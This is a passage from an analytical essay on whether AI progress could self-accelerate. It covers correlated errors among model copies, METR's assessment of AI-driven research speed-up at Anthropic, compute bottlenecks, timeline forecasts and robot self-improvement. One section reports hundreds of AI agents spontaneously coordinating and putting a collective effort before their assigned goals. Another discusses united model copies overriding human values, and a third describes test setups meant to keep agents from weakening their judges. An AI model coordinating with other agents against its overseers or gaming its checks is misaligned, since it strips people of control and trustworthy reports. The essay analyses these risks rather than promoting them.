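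Equal cost is a strict standard, and forecasts of superintelligence do not depend on teams being economical. If one agent can use only so much computing on a problem, a developer with more to spend may have to run many copies. Kim and colleagues add that agents might communicate more efficiently by sharing their internal signals directly instead of turning them into words. For robots, this would again place heavy demands on the wireless link, as Otte's swarm did with a far smaller network.

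### Votes among copies that make the same mistakes

The best case for large numbers of copies comes from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) explains that if each voter is right more often than not and they err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. If each member of such a group is wrong 20 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers, the majority is wrong 5.8 per cent of the time with five members, 1.2 per cent with eleven and about 0.1 per cent with 21.

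Now suppose the members are copies that share every mistake. They are all wrong on the same fifth of the questions, so the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time whether there are five copies or five million. Their unanimous answer may also look more trustworthy than one copy's answer, although it contains no more information.

Most real groups lie somewhere between these extremes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth, judging by how much its share of the vote varies. If γ is the correlation between the members' errors, then n members are worth:

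n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

This limit has the same form as Amdahl's law, with correlation in place of sequential work. At a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about 9.9 independent ones, and no number of voters is equivalent to more than ten. A large group can still reach the right answer if shared influences make its members less reliable but never make most of them wrong. But if some questions mislead most of the group, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those questions.

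The correlations measured so far are much higher than 0.1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested a panel of nine models from seven families and found that it was worth only about two independent votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. Some of that gap may come from weaker models outvoting a stronger one.

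Those panels mixed different models, and copies of one model should have even more in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike between models that shared a developer or underlying design, and between models that were individually more accurate. This problem may therefore be getting worse as AI improves.

However, copies of one model do not share every mistake. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so two copies can reason differently about the same question. This variety is how a vote among Choi and colleagues' five agents could beat a single attempt by almost eight percentage points. Copies can lose this variety when they talk to each other. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five copies that debated all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five copies that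 answered separately.

Mixing models, the obvious remedy for shared errors, has not yet worked well. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two small models from different developers, their errors became less alike, but the vote improved by only 0.3 percentage points. A weaker model also adds new mistakes along with new ideas. Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams of mixed models did 12.6 points worse on average than teams of only the stronger model.

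A reliable way to check answers helps much more, because the group then needs only one member to be right. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions about Colombian law, but a vote could not pick out the right answer. Suppose that a copy has a 1 per cent chance of solving a hard problem, that attempts are independent, and that a computer can test each answer. A thousand copies then have a better than 99.99 per cent chance of solving it. Mathematics and programming often allow such tests, so having many copies is far more useful there than in tasks where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. Robots can often test an idea by trying it, but a physical trial takes time and a failed one may break something.

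Even a perfect checker cannot help if every copy has the same blind spot. If each copy has zero chance of finding the solution, a thousand copies will not find it either, just as a thousand dogs could not find a geometry proof.

### Whether copies would stay united

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson treated Shulman's paper as an extra argument for the view that a single powerful mind with coherent beliefs, values and actions will soon rule the world. Copies that start with the same weights would form such a mind only if they kept the same goals while working in different places on different jobs.

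Copies of a model may stay united because they have identical training, which shapes what a model tends to pursue. If a developer trained a model to care about some result, every copy should care about it too, and each could predict the others fairly well by considering what it would do itself. An operator can also keep copies from diverging by switching them off after each job and starting new ones from the saved weights. Shulman also argues that groups that stay united would outcompete those that don't.

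Agents can also coordinate without being asked. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that about 700 of the 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages in July 2026 joined in a common effort. An Anthropic researcher quoted in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) noticed how often the agents put the collective effort before their own goals. More than one model took part, so identical weights cannot fully explain the coordination.

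Copies may, however, receive conflicting instructions. A company could run two copies of a model as the buyer and the seller in a negotiation, and each would try to get a better deal at the other's expense. Copies with the same goal can also conflict if each copy applies that goal to itself. For example, if every copy is trained to finish its own task first and they share limited computing power, they have a reason to compete.

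Copies also diverge as their experiences differ. One agent may read a forged document that another never sees, and the two will then disagree about the facts even if they share an aim. If each copy keeps learning, its aims may also change over time. Shulman himself assumed that copies would diverge. His superorganisms depend on pressures that realign their members, and those pressures could take many generations of copying and selection to have much effect.

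A shared goal is not enough to make a team capable. The agents in *CooperBench* had no reason to oppose one another, yet they did worse together than one agent did alone. Team members must also decide who does what and find out when someone changes the plan.

Copies are most likely to stay united if they have the same training and similar experience, but these similarities also lead them to make the same mistakes. An operator can make their errors more varied by training them on different material or giving them different roles, but this removes some of the similarity that was supposed to keep them united. In Shulman's view, a tightly united group could make global coordination problems easier to solve, but it could also increase the risk that the group would override human values. If the group's shared values were flawed, probably no member would object.

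## The measured speed-up of AI research at Anthropic

A company that trains AI models can use copies of its newest model to help develop the next one. If each model makes its successor arrive sooner or makes it more capable, the loop in Good's argument has begun. Until recently, most of what outsiders knew about this came from the AI companies themselves. The best outside test so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November after eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data.

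### What METR examined

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took up the time of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them:

- scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, for released and unreleased models
- figures for the computing power it used in training
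- records of how much more efficient its algorithms had become
- headcounts, amounts of code and spending on AI agents
- staff surveys and about fifteen interviews

The unreleased models made a large difference to the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone who saw only the released models could argue that capability jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. METR relied on Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models because it did not try them itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

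METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### How the index measures pace

METR measured the pace of progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Single benchmarks don't work well for this because models soon get nearly everything right, and better models then cannot score much higher.

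The index avoids this problem by giving each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the scores that best fit all the known results. For example, model A might get 50 per cent on an easy benchmark and 5 per cent on a hard one, while model B gets 95 per cent on the easy one and 50 per cent on the hard one. If model C gets 95 per cent on the hard benchmark, it is about as far above B as B is above A. The easy benchmark could not have measured C's lead over B, because B's score on it was already close to the maximum.

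METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader who redrew METR's chart puts the recent slope at 29 points a year, which makes the earlier slope about 15.

The technology writer Naam gives a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*: a gain of about five points on Epoch's index went with a doubling of METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. If the rule holds for Anthropic's version of the index, that length was doubling about every four months before October 2025 and about every two months afterwards. A straight line on the index therefore represents exponential growth in task length, and METR found that the growth was exponential both before and after the change, but faster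 after it.

### How firm the estimate is

Brinsa explains that the confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, and not METR's choice of which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is spread within a benchmark. Other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR thought that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

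When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two interpretations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The baseline is another weakness, because METR compared Anthropic only with its own past. METR acknowledges that the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Naam thinks that much of the later acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. If a normal pace for those years was 20 points a year instead of Anthropic's 15, the later pace of 29 is only 45 per cent faster.

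A single large advance can also look like a lasting acceleration. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asked whether the jump in scores with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. Later models' scores kept rising quickly, which makes a jump alone less likely. But one reader, dprkay, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the chart quite well. That fit uses few points, and it still leaves a substantial acceleration.

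METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which a program can mark as right or wrong. Scores on such tasks can rise faster than a model's usefulness. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a METR study summarised in its *Notes*, found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard set of automatic tests. However, METR also saw signs that the index had sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

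After weighing all of this together with evidence it could not publish, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Some members disagreed, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company's research can also speed up because it hires better researchers, buys more chips or finds a good idea, so a faster pace does not show that AI caused it. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

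METR reached the figure by comparing explanations. It was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not started to grow faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since. Some of the interviews support this. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that AI now let them test many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the matter.

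Measuring the speed-up directly would require similar research teams to work with and without AI for long enough to produce new models, and no company is likely to run that experiment. The 80 per cent figure is an informed judgement and deserves less confidence than the rise in benchmark scores.

Staff surveys gave far higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji and estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree.

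METR had already objected to Anthropic's use of surveys. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. Read literally, the claim meant that AI helped as much as letting every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour.

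Speed-ups of 12 times and 2 times can both be roughly right. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 55 per cent of the research work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the research as a whole would go about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55 per cent instantly, the whole would go only 2.2 times as fast. Any further gain would depend on whether AI could take over the other 45 per cent.

METR found that Anthropic's models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. The models worked mainly as assistants, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this might change soon.

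### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR concluded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he thought the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a reasonable concern about the methods, but it is less clear why it should apply to every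 measure of the results. Outsiders cannot judge how much of the redacted material was about methods and how much was about results.

Anthropic's public statements had become stronger over the previous months. In June, its *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code a day as before, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July, in a note listed in *Notes*, that the figure still implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what individual researchers could do. Tom's Hardware reports another measure, which does not depend on the amount of code. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a training program run faster, and the best result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. These figures came from Anthropic,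 and nobody had audited them.

In August, Anthropic published a risk report that described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvements. Brinsa reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate of the speed-up just below twofold and described more than twofold as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

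METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

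The estimates kept rising through the autumn. According to thezvi, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and later at about 1.7 in its document on Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer unreleased models. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He added that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

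### A faster pace and a loop that strengthens

An intelligence explosion requires a feedback loop that keeps strengthening. Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, that could be a one-off gain, like the time the Xerox 914 copier saved its users.

At first, the two cases look identical. In this illustration, progress is counted in years of work at the old pace:

| Year | One-off doubling | Pace that doubles every year |
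|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Total after four years | 7 | 15 |

METR's data end at about the second year. The next question is whether progress meets the condition in Jones's equation, that better AI adds more to research than the growing difficulty of ideas takes away. Whitfill and Cunningham's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a new model of whether the feedback from better AI to research could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

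There are some hints that the loop is strengthening. METR noted evidence that some growth rates had risen again recently. In October, employees reported twice the productivity gain they had reported a few months earlier with an older model, though such polls are weak evidence about the trend for the same reasons they are weak evidence about the size of the gain. METR saw no sign of strong diminishing returns, so it thought there was a significant risk of further acceleration.

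A better test would follow the slope through several more generations of models. If the slope stays near 29 points a year, AI has given Anthropic a valuable but limited boost. If it keeps rising after the company's hiring and spending have stopped accelerating, feedback becomes the more likely explanation.

### Whether more AI labour can replace experiments

The feedback might fail because AI research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need chips. A new training method may look excellent in theory and fail on a large model. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than it has now, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

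Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the question as a single number, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In a restaurant kitchen, gas ovens can easily replace electric ones, but cooks are a poor substitute for ovens, since a tenth cook adds little when there is only one oven.

In the simplest version of their model, labour and computing count equally. If computing stays fixed and the amount of labour rises, total research effort grows as follows:

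| Elasticity of substitution | With 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | about 330 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between chips and labour is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits research effort, however much labour is added. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as technology advances. They consider this implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could also have caused an explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, this limit disappears, and an explosion requires only that λ exceed β, the condition from Jones's equation.

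Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between computing and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, and the companies shifted strongly towards it, as they should have if the two are easy to substitute for each other. The estimate was 2.58, which favours an intelligence explosion.

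A second version of the model gave the opposite answer. It assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the newest models, so it measures the number of such experiments rather than the raw amount of computing. Because the newest models kept growing, the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies kept paying for them. The estimate was −0.10. The true value cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

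The data do not show which of the two versions is correct. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate in particular, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They also assumed that AI had contributed no labour before 2025, so their figures describe how companies substituted between chips and people, and AI systems doing research may use chips differently.

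The size of the experiments may matter more than their number. If a small test reliably predicts what will happen in an AI system a thousand times larger, a company can run a thousand small tests with the computing power that one full-size test would need. If this advantage is fixed, it doesn't affect whether an explosion happens in the model. But if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small tests, they would gradually loosen the limit that computing power places on their research.

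METR's findings are some indirect evidence that computing does not strictly limit research, because Anthropic's progress accelerated without any acceleration in training computing. However, the public report does not show how much computing went to experiments, and Anthropic could have given its researchers a larger share. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of experiment computing, data or new algorithms would stop progress within the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. A year is also short compared with the time needed to build new chip factories.

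### Shorter tasks in everyday research

Naam disputes the picture of rapid progress, using internal figures from other companies. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models succeed at real research tasks of different lengths. Google's models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks about nine minutes long. For OpenAI's models, the length at the same success rate was about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

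Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. It uses the time a skilled programmer new to the problem would need, and an expert in the area may need as little as a tenth of that. If the full tenfold difference applied, OpenAI's gap would shrink from 33 times to about three. The slow growth is harder to explain. Researchers may have given the models harder work as the models improved, which would hold the success rate down, but the published task lengths should reflect at least some of that added difficulty.

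METR's assessment is only a partial answer to Naam. It is good evidence that progress at one leading company has sped up and that AI probably contributed. It doesn't show that AI can complete long research projects, and METR says AI mostly cannot. An AI assistant that handles hundreds of ten-minute jobs a day could plausibly double a team's pace without finishing a week-long job on its own. Naam's figures and METR's are therefore compatible, and they also come from different companies.

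Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR excluded only one of these inputs, the computing power used for training. Anthropic could help settle the dispute by publishing its success rates on real research tasks, as OpenAI and Google have done.

### Forecasts that moved after the report

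Several forecasters brought their dates forward within days. The largest change came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when a superhuman AI researcher will exist, defined roughly as AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, the forecaster most optimistic about AI progress gave a 50 per cent chance of this happening before 2029. By 10 November, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028.

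They start from METR's two headline numbers. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast (on a multiplicative scale, 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). Even for its most aggressive user, their own forecasting model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4 per cent. They point out that making progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power and other things that more productive employees do not increase.

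They then used several methods to look ahead:

- Extending the recent trend in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how many of its research tasks AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that employees report gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their forecasting model that match a speed-up of 1.7 gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May.

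The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself. An error in those would move several dates together. Votes among copies of one model have the same weakness. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors. They also could not firmly explain why their previous model had been so wrong, which is a reason for caution about its new predictions.

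The forecasts also depend on which value in METR's range is correct. If the overall acceleration is 1.3, AI's contribution is only 1.23 by the same calculation. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, so at the low end of METR's range he would have been right and there would be little reason to change a forecast. If the acceleration is 3, AI's contribution would be about 2.4, and even the new dates might be too late.

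Before the report, METR's researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration. In February, Kwa had described a simple model that predicted 99 per cent automation of AI research in about 2032. METR's result is reason enough to take earlier dates seriously, but it is weaker support for any particular month in 2027, because a trend fitted to one year of one company's scores can steepen or flatten.

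Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows down by a substantial amount. In September, while METR was still at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. A joint slowdown would be the kind of defeater that Chalmers thought most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion.

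## Robots that improve how they learn

METR's assessment concerned software research, where an AI system can test many ideas just by running a program. Kurzweil's forecast also depends on the acceleration reaching robots, which would have to use their experience of the physical world to become better at learning, not only at particular jobs. Two reviews published in October 2026 looked for a robot that does this and found none.

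### Getting better at a task and getting better at learning

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, explain the difference with a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. The arm could have any of several faults, and each needs a different repair:

- The policy never produces the movement that would rescue a slipping grasp. A person can demonstrate it.
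- The arm's world model, which predicts what will happen after an action, mistakes a light touch for a firm hold. More data about contact can correct it.
- The arm has rescued this grasp before but kept no record of how. It can save the rescue as a program and use it next time.
- The arm keeps choosing the wrong repair, such as practising grasps it already makes well. Its learning procedure has to change, meaning the rules for which attempts to collect, how to judge them and how to train on them.

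A new movement, a better world model or a saved program improves what the arm does, while a better learning procedure can improve whatever it learns afterwards. A change to the learning procedure is still not recursive if engineers made it, or if a fixed program made it and would be no better at making the next one. For the improvement to be recursive, whatever revises the learning procedure must itself become better at revising it.

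A robot can therefore improve for years without recursion. Suppose the arm practises all day, a program saves the successful grasps, and the policy trains on them overnight. The arm may miss less often each morning, but the way it learns stays the same.

### Six levels of self-improvement

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, grade robots on what they change and how far the benefit extends. With the arm as an example, their levels are:

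| Level | What the robot changes by itself | Where it improves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing lasting, or only with people's help | – | A person corrects each failed grasp |
| L1 | How it does the task | The same task | The arm trains on its own successful grasps |
| L2 | Also how it learns | The same task | It also rewrites the score it uses in training |
| L3 | How it does tasks | Other tasks | A saved rescue also helps it to empty a cupboard |
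| L4 | Also how it learns | Other tasks | Its new way of choosing practice also helps it learn to open doors |
| L5 | As L4 | Other tasks | Independent tests show that each new learning procedure is better than the one before |

Two jobs count as the same task if they require the same skills in the same order. Picking up a cup from a table is the same task as picking it up from the top of a cabinet. Taking the cup out of a closed cabinet is a different task because the robot must open the door first. By this standard, many robots that seem to have learned something general have only done the same task with the objects in new places.

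L0 can include very capable robots. Zhou and colleagues place a system at L0 if its lasting improvements depend on people correcting it or labeling its attempts, because they want the higher levels to measure only what robots achieve by themselves.

### What a robot would have to show

To reach L5, a robot must pass a controlled comparison. Two copies of the robot start with the same abilities, experience and budget. One uses the robot's latest learning procedure and the other uses the previous one. An outside evaluator then tests both copies, using tasks and a scoring rule that the robot cannot read, train on or change. The copy with the latest procedure must do better, and the gain must extend across tasks. Without matched copies, a higher score might come only from extra practice or a stronger starting policy.

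Luo and colleagues propose a test that looks more closely at the cause of the gain. Suppose that an AI editor rewrites the arm's training program and keeps notes on which repairs worked. Call the editor E₀ before it has these notes and E₁ once it has them. E₁ then writes a successor, E₂, with the help of the notes, and another, E₂*, without them. If J is the success rate of robots trained by an editor's methods to deal with new failures, the test has two parts:

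J(E₁) > J(E₀)

J(E₂) > J(E₁) and J(E₂) > J(E₂*)

Passing the upper line would show that the notes made the editor better at improving robots, and passing the lower one would show that they also helped it improve itself. For example, robots trained by E₀ might succeed 70 per cent of the time and those trained by E₁ 80 per cent. The editor would pass if robots trained by E₂ then reached 86 per cent and those trained by E₂* only 83. It would fail if both reached 86, because the notes would have added nothing to the self-revision.

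The reviews differ on what evidence they accept. Zhou and colleagues accept improvement that comes from a physics simulator, but only if people write none of the changes. Luo and colleagues want direct evidence from physical machines, but allow people to set the goals and control the safety limits.

Neither test requires the gains to grow. If a robot's successive learning procedures led to success rates of 80, 85 and 87 per cent, it could be improving recursively, but gains that shrink like these would not drive an intelligence explosion.

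### Four systems that came part of the way

RoboCat, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, is an early example of a robot policy that produces its own training data. It begins with a general policy for many tasks. People demonstrate a new task, and a copy of the policy trains on the demonstrations and then practises. The general policy then trains again on the older data and the new recorded attempts. Even failures are useful, because RoboCat relabels them with the goal they achieved. For example, a failed attempt that knocked a cup aside can be used as an example of moving the cup that way.

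A learned model scored the practice attempts, but people counted the successes in the final tests. DeepMind reported that the first version succeeded 36 per cent of the time on unfamiliar tasks after 500 demonstrations of each, and that a later version more than doubled that rate. The later version had also trained on a wider range of tasks, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from practice. The study completed one cycle of practice and retraining, and the training method stayed the same.

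RECAP, from the company Physical Intelligence, learns from a robot's attempts at real jobs and from people who take over when it goes wrong. It estimates the advantage of each action, which is how much better or worse the action was than what the robot would normally do at that point. If the arm usually has a 60 per cent chance of completing a grasp from a certain position, and tilting the gripper cuts this to 40 per cent, the tilt has a negative advantage. The policy can learn from both good and bad actions because training labels each one as good or bad.

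Physical Intelligence reported that RECAP more than doubled throughput on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. But people judged which attempts had succeeded and supplied the corrections, so RECAP belongs at L0 under Zhou and colleagues' rule. It may well be more useful than many systems at higher levels, since the levels don't measure how well a robot does its job.

Eureka changes part of the learning procedure, though in simulation. A language model writes a reward, a program that scores each attempt during training. Simulated robots train with several candidate rewards, and the language model uses the results to write better rewards. For example, if the arm's reward gave points only for a quick lift, the arm might learn to crush the cup. A revised reward could subtract points for excessive force.

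Eureka's developers reported that robots performed better with its rewards than with expert-written ones on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. Researchers wrote the measure of success, and Eureka used the same measure to choose between rewards. Zhou and colleagues do not count its results as improvement across tasks, because it produced a separate reward for each task and tested the robot on that task. The language model's weights never changed either, so it gained information about one problem without getting better at writing rewards in general.

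In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI does more of the research. Each station has a robot, a computer and a coding agent. The agents read logs and research papers, change the training code, test the result on the robot, and decide what to try next. They produced policies that succeeded 99 per cent of the time at tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into place, putting pins in a box, and cutting a zip tie.

The agents built the programs that reset the scene, kept the robot safe and judged success, with guidance from people. The agents could not change these programs afterwards, so they could not raise their scores by weakening the test. However, if the program that judged success had been wrong, the agents would have worked efficiently towards the wrong result.

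More robots made the search faster but less efficient. According to Luo and colleagues, going from one station to eight cut the time to reach the target on the block-pushing task from about five hours to two. Amdahl's law would predict this speedup if nearly a third of the work had to be done sequentially. Total robot time rose from five hours to sixteen, and the agents' token use grew faster than the number of stations.

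ENPIRE came closest to recursion when its agents summarised what they had learned about inserting pins and used the summary while learning to insert a computer component. If the summary made them better researchers, this would be a step towards passing the test. But nobody ran the same search without the summary, so its effect is unknown.

### What is missing from the evidence

Luo and colleagues list fifteen robot systems whose names, papers or project materials use the language of recursive self-improvement. None passes either part of the test. Several keep notes on earlier repairs and consult them before making the next one, but these have not been compared with identical systems that lack the notes.

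PhysEvo is the closest in design. Its AI agent revises both a robot's skills and its own tools for diagnosing failures. On a real arm, it succeeded in 84 per cent of 25 trials. The same agent would need to be tested with its original tools to show whether the better diagnostic tools contributed.

AI researchers have made this kind of comparison in software. In a system called HyperAgents, one agent improves others and can also rewrite itself. On a task of designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot, the system reached a median score of 0.372, compared with 0.213 when the improving agent could not rewrite itself. The comparison used only five runs of each version and no physical robot. The result is still good evidence that self-revision can help, so the lack of a similar result for robots does not prove that it is impossible.

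Another software system, VERSE, shows why self-revision may be harder for robots. When VERSE revised its own methods without running tests, it found nothing better than its original ones. With tests, it solved 41.05 per cent of a set of programming problems, compared with 39.20 per cent for a version that could not revise its methods. The difference is small and comes from a single run of each version, but it fits the view that self-revision needs reliable tests, which are easy to run in software.

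### Why the physical loop is slower

A robot often cannot tell whether it has succeeded. In a study described by Luo and colleagues, 13 AI systems judged 2,197 attempts at handling objects, some real and some simulated. The best system had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that involved a lot of contact.

Errors on this scale can spoil a robot's training data. Suppose an arm succeeds in 20 of 100 grasps, and a judge recognises 77 per cent of successes and 77 per cent of failures. The judge will accept about 15 successes and 18 failures, so more than half of the grasps the arm then trains on will be failures. In one simulated experiment, an agent saved a faulty program for judging success. Of the 699 later attempts the program accepted, about 91 per cent were failures. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6 per cent, while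 two similar runs without the program reached 15.5 and 23.6 per cent.

Even with a perfect judge, it takes many trials to tell a real improvement from luck, and the number rises as robots get better. The figures below assume that engineers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Each trial takes two minutes, including the time needed to put everything back:

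| Improvement in success rate | Trials of each version | Time on one robot |
|---|---|---|
| From 80% to 90% | about 200 | 13 hours |
| From 90% to 95% | about 430 | 29 hours |
| From 98% to 99% | about 2,300 | 6 days |

Each of these changes halves the failure rate, but confirming the last takes more than ten times as long as confirming the first. In Ord's terms, testing lengthens the generation time as the robot's failure rate falls. A hundred robots could finish the longest test in about an hour and a half, so a large fleet mostly removes the wait. But the fleet still has to make 4,600 attempts, which wear down the robots, and reset the scene for each one.

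An AI system that thinks for a long time also delays the robot it controls. When GPT-6 Astra controlled a humanoid robot directly, it spent about 90 per cent of each run deliberating, and one attempt at handling an object took over an hour. Trials on other robots ended early because motors overheated or safety systems stopped the machine. This delay doesn't show up in simulators that pause the simulated world while the model decides.

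Practice also wears out grippers, shifts cameras and breaks objects. An engineer can restore earlier software in seconds, but this does not mend a crushed cup, and the earlier policy may not suit a worn gripper. Luo and colleagues point out that time invested in learning has to be recovered before such a change makes the investment useless. If an automatic reset routine takes 40 hours of robot time to develop and saves three minutes per trial, the robot needs 800 trials to recover that time. If a new gripper made the routine useless after 500 trials, the routine would have saved only 25 hours.

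### When a robot's own data stop helping

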